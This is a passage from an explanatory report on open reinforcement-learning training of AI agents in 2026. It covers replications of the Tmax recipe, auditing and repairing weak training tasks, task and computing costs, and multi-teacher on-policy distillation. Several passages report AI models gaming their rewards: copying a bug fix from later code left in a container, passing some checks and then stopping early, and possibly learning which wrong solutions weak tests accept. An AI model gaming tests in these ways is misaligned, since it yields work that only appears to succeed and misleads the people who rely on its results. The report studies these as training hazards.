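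The gains mostly carried over when the team replaced its harness with OpenCode, in which the agent works through code and file commands instead of office tools. The smaller model transferred better, probably because during training it had come to rely on running code, while the larger one kept using the office tools. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Mercor's comparison of gains doesn't support its conclusion that the data mattered more than the algorithm. The best single choice added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12, but the larger gain combines the effects of the tasks, the algorithm and everything else in the run. Mercor did not train on a different set of tasks to isolate the contribution of its own. It also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the 1,928 tasks used for training. It wrote the benchmark too, in the same format, although the benchmark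 and the training tasks share no simulated companies or prompts.

The release includes the training code, the weights and the evaluation transcripts, but not the training tasks. An outsider can check the scores and reuse the method, but can't repeat the run without buying the data or writing similar tasks.

### What other groups did with Tmax

*Tmax* is the best test case because its release was complete. The easiest way to reuse it is to run the finished models, as *Mid-Harness* (2026) does, adding a method for choosing among candidate actions while the agent works. Three other groups trained on the Tmax tasks, but none reran the recipe unchanged.

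*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University, is the closest to a replication. The researchers kept Tmax's starting models, harness, algorithm and most of its settings, but ran the agents in containers on their own machines. Their main change was to the tasks. They checked each one against a list of faults, such as a test too weak to enforce the instructions, and found at least one fault in more than 60%. They then had GPT-5.4 try the rest twice and dropped the tasks it failed both times. About 3,500 remained, less than 30% of the original set.

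Training on this smaller set produced gains that were on average 106% larger than Tmax's on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Yao and colleagues took the Tmax scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the training, so differences in sandboxes could account for some of the gap. Averages of percentage gains can also depend heavily on a model that had hardly improved with Tmax. Even so, an unconnected team got the recipe to work on models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is decent evidence that know-how has spread.

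In their November revision, Ivison and colleagues say this work inspired their own audit, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76.4% of the tasks had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Another 10.9% had the answer in their files. They had the model repair the tasks it could and dropped the rest. The two audits used different criteria, so the exact shares mean little, but both found problems in most of the tasks. Using stricter filters, *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) kept only 127 of the 47,678 public terminal tasks it collected.

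*CoTrace* (2026) describes a more ambitious change, which alternates between training the model and rewriting its harness. Its developers used Tmax's trainer, algorithm and tasks, but with far less computing:

| Setting | Tmax | CoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 32 | 8 |
| Tasks per update | 8 | 4 |
| Total attempts | 128,000 | 2,304 per round |
| Token limit per attempt | 65,536 | 16,384 |
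| KL penalty $\beta$ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Harness | Fixed | Revised between rounds |
| Servers | 8 | 1 |

At first every attempt scored zero because the model never submitted its work. The developers suspected the token limit and raised it until the share of attempts cut off fell from 88% to zero, but the model still submitted nothing. The prompt lacked instructions for submitting, because their software had discarded the task template when it reset the environment and another setting had overwritten the only other mention of how to submit. This happened to a team with working code, a tested algorithm and thousands of tasks, and from the outside it looked exactly as if the model was too weak for the task.

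After the repair, the 9-billion-parameter model and its harness went from solving 78 of 102 held-out Tmax tasks to solving 90. RL accounted for seven of the additional tasks and changes to the harness for five. The same 102 tasks were also used to choose which changes to keep, so the score of 90 is somewhat inflated. A further round of RL lowered the score to 85.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the original harness, the gain almost disappeared, with the trained model solving about one task more than the untrained model's average of 18.7 out of 89. This contrasts with Mercor's result and with Tmax, where at least half of the gain remained after each change of harness. Yu, Peng and colleagues also found in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) that gains carried over to unfamiliar harnesses. CoTrace's three successful rounds used fewer than 7,000 attempts in total, so the model may have learned little beyond how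 to work with its particular harness.

The third group, from Tencent and several universities, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the Tmax tasks (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *T1*). They used PPO with an untrained value model and rewarded only complete success. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, less than the 49.4% that the same model had reached through fine-tuning on examples. The system ran but the result was still disappointing, which is an exception to Wang's conclusion. Ivison and colleagues' largest model also started from a similar score and barely improved. Models that strong may have little left to learn from Tmax's tasks.

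Yang and colleagues blamed the reward, which gave no credit for partial progress on hard tasks. They kept the Tmax tasks only to prepare the value model. For the main run, they used 15,000 tasks of their own, with checks that report each requirement separately. They set the reward to the number of checks passed divided by 20. This run started from the fine-tuned model and reached 64.0%. The tasks, reward, starting point and value model all changed together, so it is hard to say how much the new reward contributed.

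### What teams can look up and what they still have to find out

A team starting in late 2026 can look up much that earlier teams learned by trial. Mercor's guide starts with checking the environment, then moves to comparing probabilities between the generation and training software, running a small trial, and finally doing the full run. The *T1* and *CoTrace* papers both record what failed. The shared software has also improved. For a February run, Raoof and colleagues used their own modified copies of SkyRL and of Harbor, a program that manages agents and their sandboxes. In June, Wang complained that Harbor supported training with only one harness. By September, Mercor was running its own harness on unmodified versions of SkyRL and Harbor.

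Written advice conflicts on how closely the generation and training software must agree on token probabilities. Large Qwen models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Yang and colleagues found that the two pieces of software could use different sub-networks for the same token, so they recorded the choices made during generation and replayed them during training. Together with exact handling of tokens, this cut the average gap in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013. Mercor trained similar models without replay and treats any gap below 0.03 as healthy, a standard that Yang and colleagues' setup already met before these changes.

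Partial credit also had different effects in different studies. It seemed to help Yang and colleagues, but when Yao and colleagues tried it on different tasks, their agents learned to pass some of the checks and then stop early. This happened after fine-tuning on a narrow range of examples, but not after fine-tuning on more varied ones.

Other problems come from particular combinations of components that earlier teams could not have documented. Wang's group traced invalid gradients to Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of layer in Qwen3.5, and Mercor found that these layers gave incorrect results when combined with two features of its generation software. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, a mismatch between two length settings caused 98.3% of the agents' attempts to summarize their own history to fail. The agents lost the record of their earlier steps and repeated them, which looked on the charts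 like longer and more thorough work.

Rare faults are also more likely to occur in long runs. Each training step in Yang and colleagues' run took about an hour, and their best model came after 110 steps. Over about 110 hours, a fault with a 1% chance of occurring in any hour has about a two-in-three chance of occurring at least once.

*What Broke & Why* describes a training framework as "an engine, not a driving lesson", and says the judgment about which setting to change is scattered across bug reports and blog posts. People also carry some of that judgment from one project to another. Charlie Ruan, the first person credited in Mercor's guide, also co-wrote *OpenThoughts-Agent*. Ivison and Lambert commented on the guide, and its developers tried DPPO because of the *Tmax* paper. SkyRL's developers worked on the run, and Anyscale helped set up the cluster.

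These results fit the know-how view better than the base-model view, since several teams found and fixed faults in one another's work. But the strongest results came from teams with company researchers, and nearly all of the models were Qwen. Each team also trained on one broad kind of task, so none tested the simplified-recipe view's main prediction, that open recipes break down when a team tries to combine several domains in one model.

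## The training tasks, computing and money that a small team still needs

A team that downloads a working recipe still needs tasks to train on and machines to run them. Math tasks cost almost nothing, but agent tasks also require a working environment and a reliable test of success. Leading developers buy agent tasks under contracts that can exceed $1 million a quarter, so a small team has to get them some other way.

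### Why good tasks are scarce

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people who build environments or train models on them. One environment can sometimes serve many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds, while a snapshot of a software project often supports only one.

Building the environment a model trains in is mostly ordinary programming. Writing the grader, which scores the result, is harder, and getting it right takes many rounds of revision. The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking. For example, if a bug-fixing task comes from a public project, the container may still hold later versions of the code, and a model can copy the fix from them.

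The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, nobody can tell whether the task is hard or impossible until a person has solved it. Task writers also need close supervision, partly because they may hand the work to a language model.

Automatically converting existing material into training tasks loses most of it. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). Tasks that people have vetted can also be faulty. OpenAI checked 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, found real faults in 59.4% of them and stopped using the benchmark, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on companies that sell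 training data.

Many public training tasks are available. Besides their own tasks, Ivison and colleagues trained on 12 public sets with about 146,500 tasks in total. But all 12 sets consist of command-line or software work, and strict filtering might leave few of their tasks.

### How Tmax generates tasks

For each Tmax task, a program draws a value from each of nine lists, which Ivison and colleagues call axes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then turns the nine values into an instruction, a container definition, a set of files and a test.

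| Axis | Number of choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 9 | Security |
| Type of skill | 4–7 per domain | Web security |
| Particular skills | 20–40 per domain, of which 3–5 are drawn | Verifying checksums |
| Persona | 6–18 per domain | Someone investigating an alert at 3 a.m. |
| Programming language | 8 | Rust |
| Length | 4 | 30–60 commands |
| Kinds of command | 3 | Shell commands, code and system services |
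| Supplied material | 7 | An audio file, or a program without its source code |
| Kind of test | 5 | Comparison on random inputs |

The first three lists come from earlier work by Pi and colleagues, and the other six are new. Even without the skills and personas, there are 9 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 30,240 possible combinations. The agent can read only text, so it has to use a program in the container to transcribe any recording or image in a task.

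Four of the five kinds of test have a setting that makes the task easier or harder:

| Test | A solution passes if | Way to make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The output matches a stored answer | – |
| Threshold | A measurement is good enough, such as a program running 1.3 times faster | Raise the threshold |
| Good and bad samples | A filter blocks every malicious item and lets every harmless one through | Add samples |
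| Random inputs | A program gives the same output as a reference on $N$ random inputs | Raise $N$ |
| Live requests | A server answers real web or mail requests correctly | Add protocols |

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a program is correct when the test uses more inputs. A program that gives the wrong output for 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 random inputs, but only a 0.7% chance with 500.

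Ivison and colleagues wanted their set to include tasks that the model solves only some of the time. On a sample of 250 of their tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 49% of the time with one attempt, compared with 92% on the Endless Terminals tasks. They also spread the tasks evenly over nine domains, while 95% of SWE-Smith, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, falls in one domain. It is less clear that this balance matters. The same 9-billion-parameter model scored 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when trained on their tasks and 27.3% when trained on SWE-Smith, a difference of about one standard error. On the easier Terminal-Bench Lite, the model trained on their tasks scored 5.4 points higher, a difference of about two standard errors.

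### The audit and the repair

Other projects often have a strong model solve each new task to prove that it is possible. Ivison and colleagues skipped this expensive step because their training software discards groups in which every attempt fails. But that filter does nothing about tasks that are too easy to cheat on. The November audit by GPT-5.6 Sol covered all 14,601 original tasks, and the model then repaired those with the three commonest faults:

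| Judge's finding | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too weak to enforce the instruction | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer or tests already in the container | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
| No fault | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |
| Instruction and test contradict each other | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other faults | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |

About 92% of the final 13,565 tasks are therefore rewritten versions of tasks that the judge had found faulty. Ivison and colleagues checked that the repaired containers could be built, but they didn't run the classification again, so how many weak tests remain is unknown.

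They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the tasks before and after repair, and on a smaller set that the model had written itself:

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| After repair | 65.6% | 29.6% |
| About 3,100 written by Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 27.3% |

Ivison and colleagues call the improvement from repair significant. It is a little over two standard errors on Terminal-Bench Lite, which is fairly convincing, but only about one standard error on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs.

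More surprisingly, the unrepaired tasks produced about two thirds of the full gain on one benchmark and three quarters on the other, even though more than three quarters of their tests were too weak. Rad and colleagues' analysis of unreliable checkers offers an explanation. A test that accepts every correct solution and 60% of wrong ones still has $J = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. But that analysis assumes the error rates are fixed. A model that trains for longer may learn which wrong solutions pass, and the same weak tests would then do more harm.

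### Whether a small team needs a stronger closed model

For the self-written set, Ivison and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B in every role, including audit and repair. The resulting tasks produced more than three quarters of the full set's gain on Terminal-Bench Lite. The researchers argue that this works because making a task can be easier than solving it. For example, someone who isn't good at sudoku can still create a puzzle by removing numbers from a finished grid.

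So a team doesn't need a closed model to write tasks, at least for a 9-billion-parameter agent doing command-line work, but it still needs a capable one. Qwen3.5-9B had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and Ivison and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work with weaker or stronger models. A stronger agent may also need harder tasks than it can write for itself. Their 27-billion-parameter model hardly improved even with the tasks that Gemini had written. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that involve large codebases, because these are hard to generate from scratch.

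### What leading developers pay

People in the industry told Barber and Denain that tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, and rarely $20,000 for complicated software work. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a set the size of Tmax's would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million, though the tasks on sale are presumably sounder than most of Gemini's. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. The newsletter andersonbcdefg puts copies of Salesforce and the project tracker Linear at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and occasionally millions.

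Prices stay high because experts' time is expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and passes roughly two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. These figures are from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026), 茄子's Chinese summary of a report in The Information. In July 2026 Mercor also bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

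Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal for an environment costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most of which kept their products closed and sold them under exclusive contracts. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Computing costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

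Some research groups publish their method but not their training tasks. Ivison and colleagues name two such projects for command-line work, Nemotron-Terminal and Terminal-Universe. NVIDIA, which developed Nemotron-Terminal, has been more open elsewhere, releasing recipes, data and RL environments with the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*.

Small teams may benefit indirectly from the private market. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though the share spent on environments is unknown. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments contributed a lot to two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, anyone who starts from one of these models benefits from training on tasks they could not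 see or afford themselves, which counts in favour of the base-model view.

China also has a domestic market for such data. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a person using an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a record of office work that includes every operation.

### Shared stores and standards

Prime Intellect, which develops open RL software, launched the Environments Hub, a public store of RL environments, on 27 August 2025. The hub was meant to give people outside the leading laboratories access to RL infrastructure, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), which summarizes an interview with the company's Will Brown. Contributors build environments with a library called verifiers, which packages tasks with the rules for interacting with the model and the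 functions that score it. The company pays bounties for environments it wants, such as copies of well-known benchmarks, AI research exercises and questions from textbooks.

The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* presents verifiers, the Hub, the company's sandbox service and its training program, prime-rl. Many environments on the Hub don't need a full container, which makes them cheaper to run than Tmax's.

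Meta and Hugging Face introduced another standard, OpenEnv, in October 2025. It gives every environment the same few commands, such as "reset", which starts a task, and "step", which carries out an action and returns the result. A training program that supports these commands can use any OpenEnv environment without special code for each.

A shared format would have saved several of the teams in the previous section some work, but it doesn't show whether a test is good or weak. Someone could package all 11,160 of Tmax's weak tests in either format, and they would run without errors. In late November 2026, Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, still listed open-source RL environments among the field's vastly underexplored questions, particularly how to create open data by methods that scale.

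### Reinforcement learning on work without automatic tests

A program can check whether a file is sorted or a server is running, but not whether a legal memo is good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an attempt to apply RL to work that a program can't check, in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company started from GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model. Instead of a program's test, it used a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet, and combined the marks into the reward.

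The difficulty lies in the wording of the criteria. In one of the company's examples, an agent has to tell a board that it can approve a financial forecast now, but that lawyers must still clear the wording for outside use. Paper Instruments tried three criteria on six possible answers, three complete and three incomplete:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the phrase "sole forecast basis" and puts the approval request before the legal caveat | Rejects two of the complete answers |
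| Provides a useful forecast update | Accepts all six |
| Separates what the board can approve now from what still needs the lawyers | Accepts only the complete answers |

The company considered taking tasks from records of real users, having experts write them, and generating them automatically. It decided against user records because they omit too much of what users mean. A user who asks about the ten largest medical technology companies may mean the largest by revenue, and a rubric based on that user's reaction would penalize an agent that ranked them by market value. To use these records, the company would also have had to recreate the exact state of the user's files for every new attempt. Tasks written by experts avoid the ambiguity but cost too much to produce in large numbers, so the company generated all of its tasks automatically.

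Paper Instruments' Ultramarine improved on GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. On the company's own test suite, it scored 59.3, compared with 52.0 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 57.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It cost $0.13 per task, while Fable cost $8.19. The 4.1-point average is a safer estimate of the improvement over GLM-5.3 Flash than the 7.3-point gain on the company's suite, because Paper Instruments wrote both that suite and the training tasks. The company's *Ultramarine 1 Flash* page links to the training code and lists the weights as "coming soon".

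Much smaller groups can also use a model's judgments as the reward. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how three people used GRPO to train a language model to write programs that draw watercolours. Another model compared each picture with two from a hand-rated collection, choosing the better one each time, and these choices determined the reward.

### The cost of one Tmax run

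A Tmax run usually took one to two days on eight servers, or 64 H100s at the standard eight per server. The cloud provider Spheron lists eight H100s at $21.20 an hour, or $2.65 per chip. Ivison and colleagues ran their own sandboxes but estimated that Daytona would charge about $3,150 for a run of the 9-billion-parameter model.

| | One day | Two days |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1,536 | 3,072 |
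| Chips | $4,070 | $8,140 |
| Hosted sandboxes | $3,150 | $3,150 |
| Total | $7,220 | $11,290 |

This leaves out salaries, evaluation, and the calls to Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol that produced the tasks.

Part of the money goes on attempts that teach the model nothing. Each update needed eight tasks that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and to find them the software typically discarded another five to seven that the model failed every time. Tasks that are too easy waste even more. By the end of the run on Endless Terminals, the software was generating seven times as many attempts as it could use, because the model solved most tasks on every attempt.

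Tools can also cost more than the sandboxes. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues compared training web-search agents on live search with training them on a local collection of pages that imitates it. The local collection cut the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. When tested on the live web, agents trained on the local collection did at least as well as those trained on live search.

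A small team can also get away with cheaper tasks than a leading developer. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that they are a false economy. If a task takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, training on it costs

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

per run, or $2,400 over five runs, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense. Mechanize sells such tasks, and $15 per million is closer to a retail price than to a developer's own costs. The real figure is uncertain. A post on Redwood Research's blog put it at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and a commenter replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

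Tmax is far outside that range. A 500-step run uses about 14 tasks per update, or roughly 7,000 in total, so computing and sandboxes cost between $1 and $2 per task. At that price, it makes sense to generate thousands of imperfect tasks and let the training software discard many of them, but this would be wasteful for a developer who spends hundreds of dollars on each task.

### Finding settings that work

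A team can budget for a single run only if it already knows what to run. The published Tmax results alone include 19 runs: 13 comparing sets of tasks, four on other models, one on the unrepaired tasks and one on the self-written ones. If each took one to two days on the same hardware, the chip time would cost between $77,000 and $155,000 in total. That estimate excludes early trials, collapsed runs and the comparisons of group size.

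Lambert estimates that finding a baseline, a first set-up that trains reliably, costs anywhere from $10,000 to more than $1 million. The Tmax total falls well within that range. The 400,000 GPU-hours used for Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes would cost over $1 million even at the H100 rate.

*Terminal-Bench-RL* shows that a skilled developer can build a strong agent without the money to train a model. Danau5tin, working alone, wrote training software for command-line agents and ran it stably on 32 H100s, but couldn't afford a full training run, which would have cost at least £30,000. Danau5tin instead took an existing Qwen3 model and, without training it further, gave it a well-designed harness. It became the highest-scoring Qwen3 agent on Terminal-Bench at the time.

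### Ways to make training cheaper

**Low-rank adapters.** Ordinary training changes every weight in the model, and for each one the software commonly stores about 16 bytes of weights, gradients and running averages. For a model of 744 billion parameters, that comes to about 12 terabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large matrix $W$ and trains two thin ones whose product is added to it:

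$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Training doesn't change the frozen weights, so they can be stored at 4 bits each, which brings 744 billion parameters down to about 370 gigabytes.

RL may need very few trainable parameters to store what it learns. A success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so the 128,000 attempts in a Tmax run provide at most 128,000 bits. Even one pair of adapter matrices can store much more than that.

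Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes using this approach on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, with a single server of eight B200 chips. Spheron listed B200s from $10.17 an hour on 16 November 2026, so the server would cost about $1,950 a day at that price. The 4-bit model at first didn't fit in memory, the adapter loaded the wrong weights on most of the chips without any error message, and the reward collapsed until the team removed a regularization term. A small team can save on chips this way, but it needs more expertise.

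**Better software for full training.** A team can also train all the weights of a very large open model. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports training GLM-5 on software tasks with 28 servers of H200 chips, at under five minutes per update of 256 attempts, the same update size as Tmax's. At that speed, 500 updates would take up to 42 hours. Renting the servers at Spheron's listed price of $38.40 an hour each would cost up to about $45,000. That is a modest increase over Tmax's cost, given that GLM-5 has about 80 times as many parameters as Tmax's 9-billion-parameter model.

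**Hosted training.** With a service such as Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, the customer writes the training loop and supplies the data and rewards, while the provider runs the machines. This spares a small team many of the faults that Patronus AI had to track down, but the team still needs its own tasks and a sound grader. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that customers could fine-tune the company's 594-billion-parameter model on Tinker before the company released the weights.

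Start-ups sell a fuller service in which they do the RL, usually on Qwen models, for businesses that bring their own tasks. Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that some charged a fifth of what a customer would pay on OpenAI's platform but often lost money, so prices that low may not last.

RL is easier than pre-training to spread across distant computers because most of the work is generating attempts, and the machines doing that don't need to exchange data with one another. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts generated on contributors' computers around the world. Generation, model updates and the delivery of new weights ran independently, so slow or unreliable machines didn't hold up the others.

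At two bytes per parameter, each new set of weights is 64 gigabytes, which takes more than eight minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A system called SHARDCAST passed the files through a tree of servers so that one machine didn't have to send them all. A contributor might cheat by running a smaller model, so another component, TOPLOC, checked a compact fingerprint of each computation.

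The experiment in scattered training worked technically, but the model improved only a little on its starting point, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect, which developed the method, has since found a single cluster more practical for its larger models, and trained INTELLECT-3 on one with up to 512 H200 chips. The GLM-5 figures also come from conventional servers.

### Who can afford what

A university lab with $10,000 can train a small command-line agent if it uses a published recipe, public tasks and settings that work the first time. With about $100,000, it can run enough comparisons to find something new. Ivison and colleagues warn, however, that running many containers at once is still expensive or difficult in open software, which may keep this kind of research out of reach for academic groups.

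A young company can afford to train a specialized model. Paper Instruments did so for office work, and BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a model that the company trained with RL on physics research tasks written by physicists. Both companies started from GLM-5.3 Flash, so neither had to pay for pre-training or general post-training. In August 2025, TBPN Digest put the cost of a meaningful RL run at hundreds of thousands of dollars and called it a barrier for agent start-ups. A narrow project in late 2026 can cost far less if the company can make its own tasks.

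Complete post-training for a general model, by contrast, is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, according to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk Lambert (2026) gave at Cornell University in November. Lambert cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL would take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

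Longer tasks are one reason. Lambert also showed figures from a production run at Microsoft, where the median attempt at a software task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 25 to 30 turns for Tmax. If Tmax's 128,000 attempts took 93 minutes each, finishing them in two days would require running more than 4,100 sandboxes continuously.

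## How far the leading developers' methods have moved on

The RL inside the leading recipes has changed less since R1 than the way developers combine their RL runs. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Microsoft all trained their 2026 models with GRPO or a close variant of it. But many developers now train several specialist models, each by RL in one domain such as coding or search, and then merge the specialists into one. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training, so the comparison has to rely on companies that do.)

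### From one RL run to several specialists

DeepSeek moved away from R1's pipeline in steps, as Lambert and Timbers describe in the Interconnects discussion. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it trained six specialist models with RL, fine-tuned one model on their outputs, and finished with a single GRPO run on a mixture of tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and replaced the final GRPO run with a different way of merging them.

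When one reinforcement-learning run mixes several domains, improving one skill can damage another, and each domain gets only a small share of every update. NVIDIA's mixed run for Nemotron 3 Ultra used 512 tasks per update across about 15 kinds of work, or about 34 per kind if split equally.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

The new way of merging is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi introduced it in January 2026 in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), building on earlier work with single teachers. It goes like this:

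1. The developer trains one teacher for each domain, usually by SFT and then by RL with that domain's own rewards.
2. The student, which is the general model that will become the product, attempts a task from one of the domains.
3. The software passes the finished attempt to the teacher for that domain. The teacher generates nothing. The software only computes how probable the teacher would have made each token, given the text before it.
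4. Each token gets its own advantage, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{T}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

5. The software updates the student as in ordinary RL, so tokens with positive advantages become likelier and those with negative ones less likely.

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
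| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write at a given point, this advantage is minus the reverse KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Raising the average advantage therefore brings the student closer to the teacher. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the sum. The forward version uses the teacher's.

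The difference between reverse and forward KL matters when the two models disagree. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two ways of starting a solution and the student picks one of them 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the teacher has the 99% preference and the student splits evenly, the two figures swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student fairly lightly for using only one of the teacher's approaches, and much more heavily for doing things the teacher rarely does.

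Feedback on every token makes it easier to credit individual steps. In the earlier example, the agent deletes its own work with its 30th command. A good teacher would assign reasonable probabilities to the first 29 commands and a very low one to the deletion, so most of the penalty would fall on the deletion.

The student can also learn from a single failed attempt, because the teacher can score it. NVIDIA used 1,024 tasks per update with one attempt at each, and found no benefit from more attempts per task. But training the teacher usually still took ordinary RL, with tasks, sandboxes and occasional successes.

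*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line modification of GRPO. This is accurate for the formula, and it explains how the method could spread quickly among groups that already had RL software. Producing the teachers and making them compatible with the student is the difficult part.

### Three versions of the method

Xiaomi trained about six teacher models, including ones for search, coding, mathematics and safety. By default, it adds a second advantage, based on whether the attempt succeeded, to the one from the teacher, so that the student is rewarded for succeeding as well as for imitating the teacher. Its agent training used about 320,000 tasks, roughly 24 times as many as Tmax's final set.

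The merged model beat its best teacher or came within a point of it on six of the seven benchmarks where a separate teacher had been ahead. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, against the teacher's 74.2%. The exception was BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. There the model rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, against the teacher's 51.7%. The model's creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, so merging still involved some trade-off between skills.

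*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger version. DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings close to those of earlier models and trained separate specialists even for different amounts of reasoning. It found the advantage in step 4 too noisy, because the value depends on the single token the student sampled. DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable, so it instead computes the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

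For an attempt of 60,000 tokens, one teacher's full output would contain at least six billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek therefore stores a much shorter vector from the teacher's last layer and recomputes the full output as needed during training.

DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job at any time to free chips for more urgent work, which small teams would seldom have to deal with. If the software restarted interrupted attempts from scratch, short attempts would be more likely to finish, and the model would gradually learn to write shorter answers. To prevent this, DeepSeek logs every token as the model generates it, so an attempt can resume where it stopped. DeepSeek also runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

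NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) provides the best evidence of what merging adds, because it gives scores after each stage. NVIDIA fine-tuned the 550-billion-parameter model, trained it with mixed RL, and then merged in more than ten teachers over two rounds. It trained some of the second-round teachers from the result of the first round.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After mixed RL | After merging | Teacher |
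|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Merging closed most of the gap between student and teacher on agent tasks, and the student scored higher than its teacher on Terminal-Bench. On Humanity's Last Exam, merging closed only 17% of the gap. NVIDIA's explanation is that this teacher was trained on many worked solutions that the student never saw. The student rarely wrote reasoning of that kind, so the teacher had little of it to reinforce. Like GRPO, on-policy distillation therefore works best on behaviour that the student already shows some of the time.

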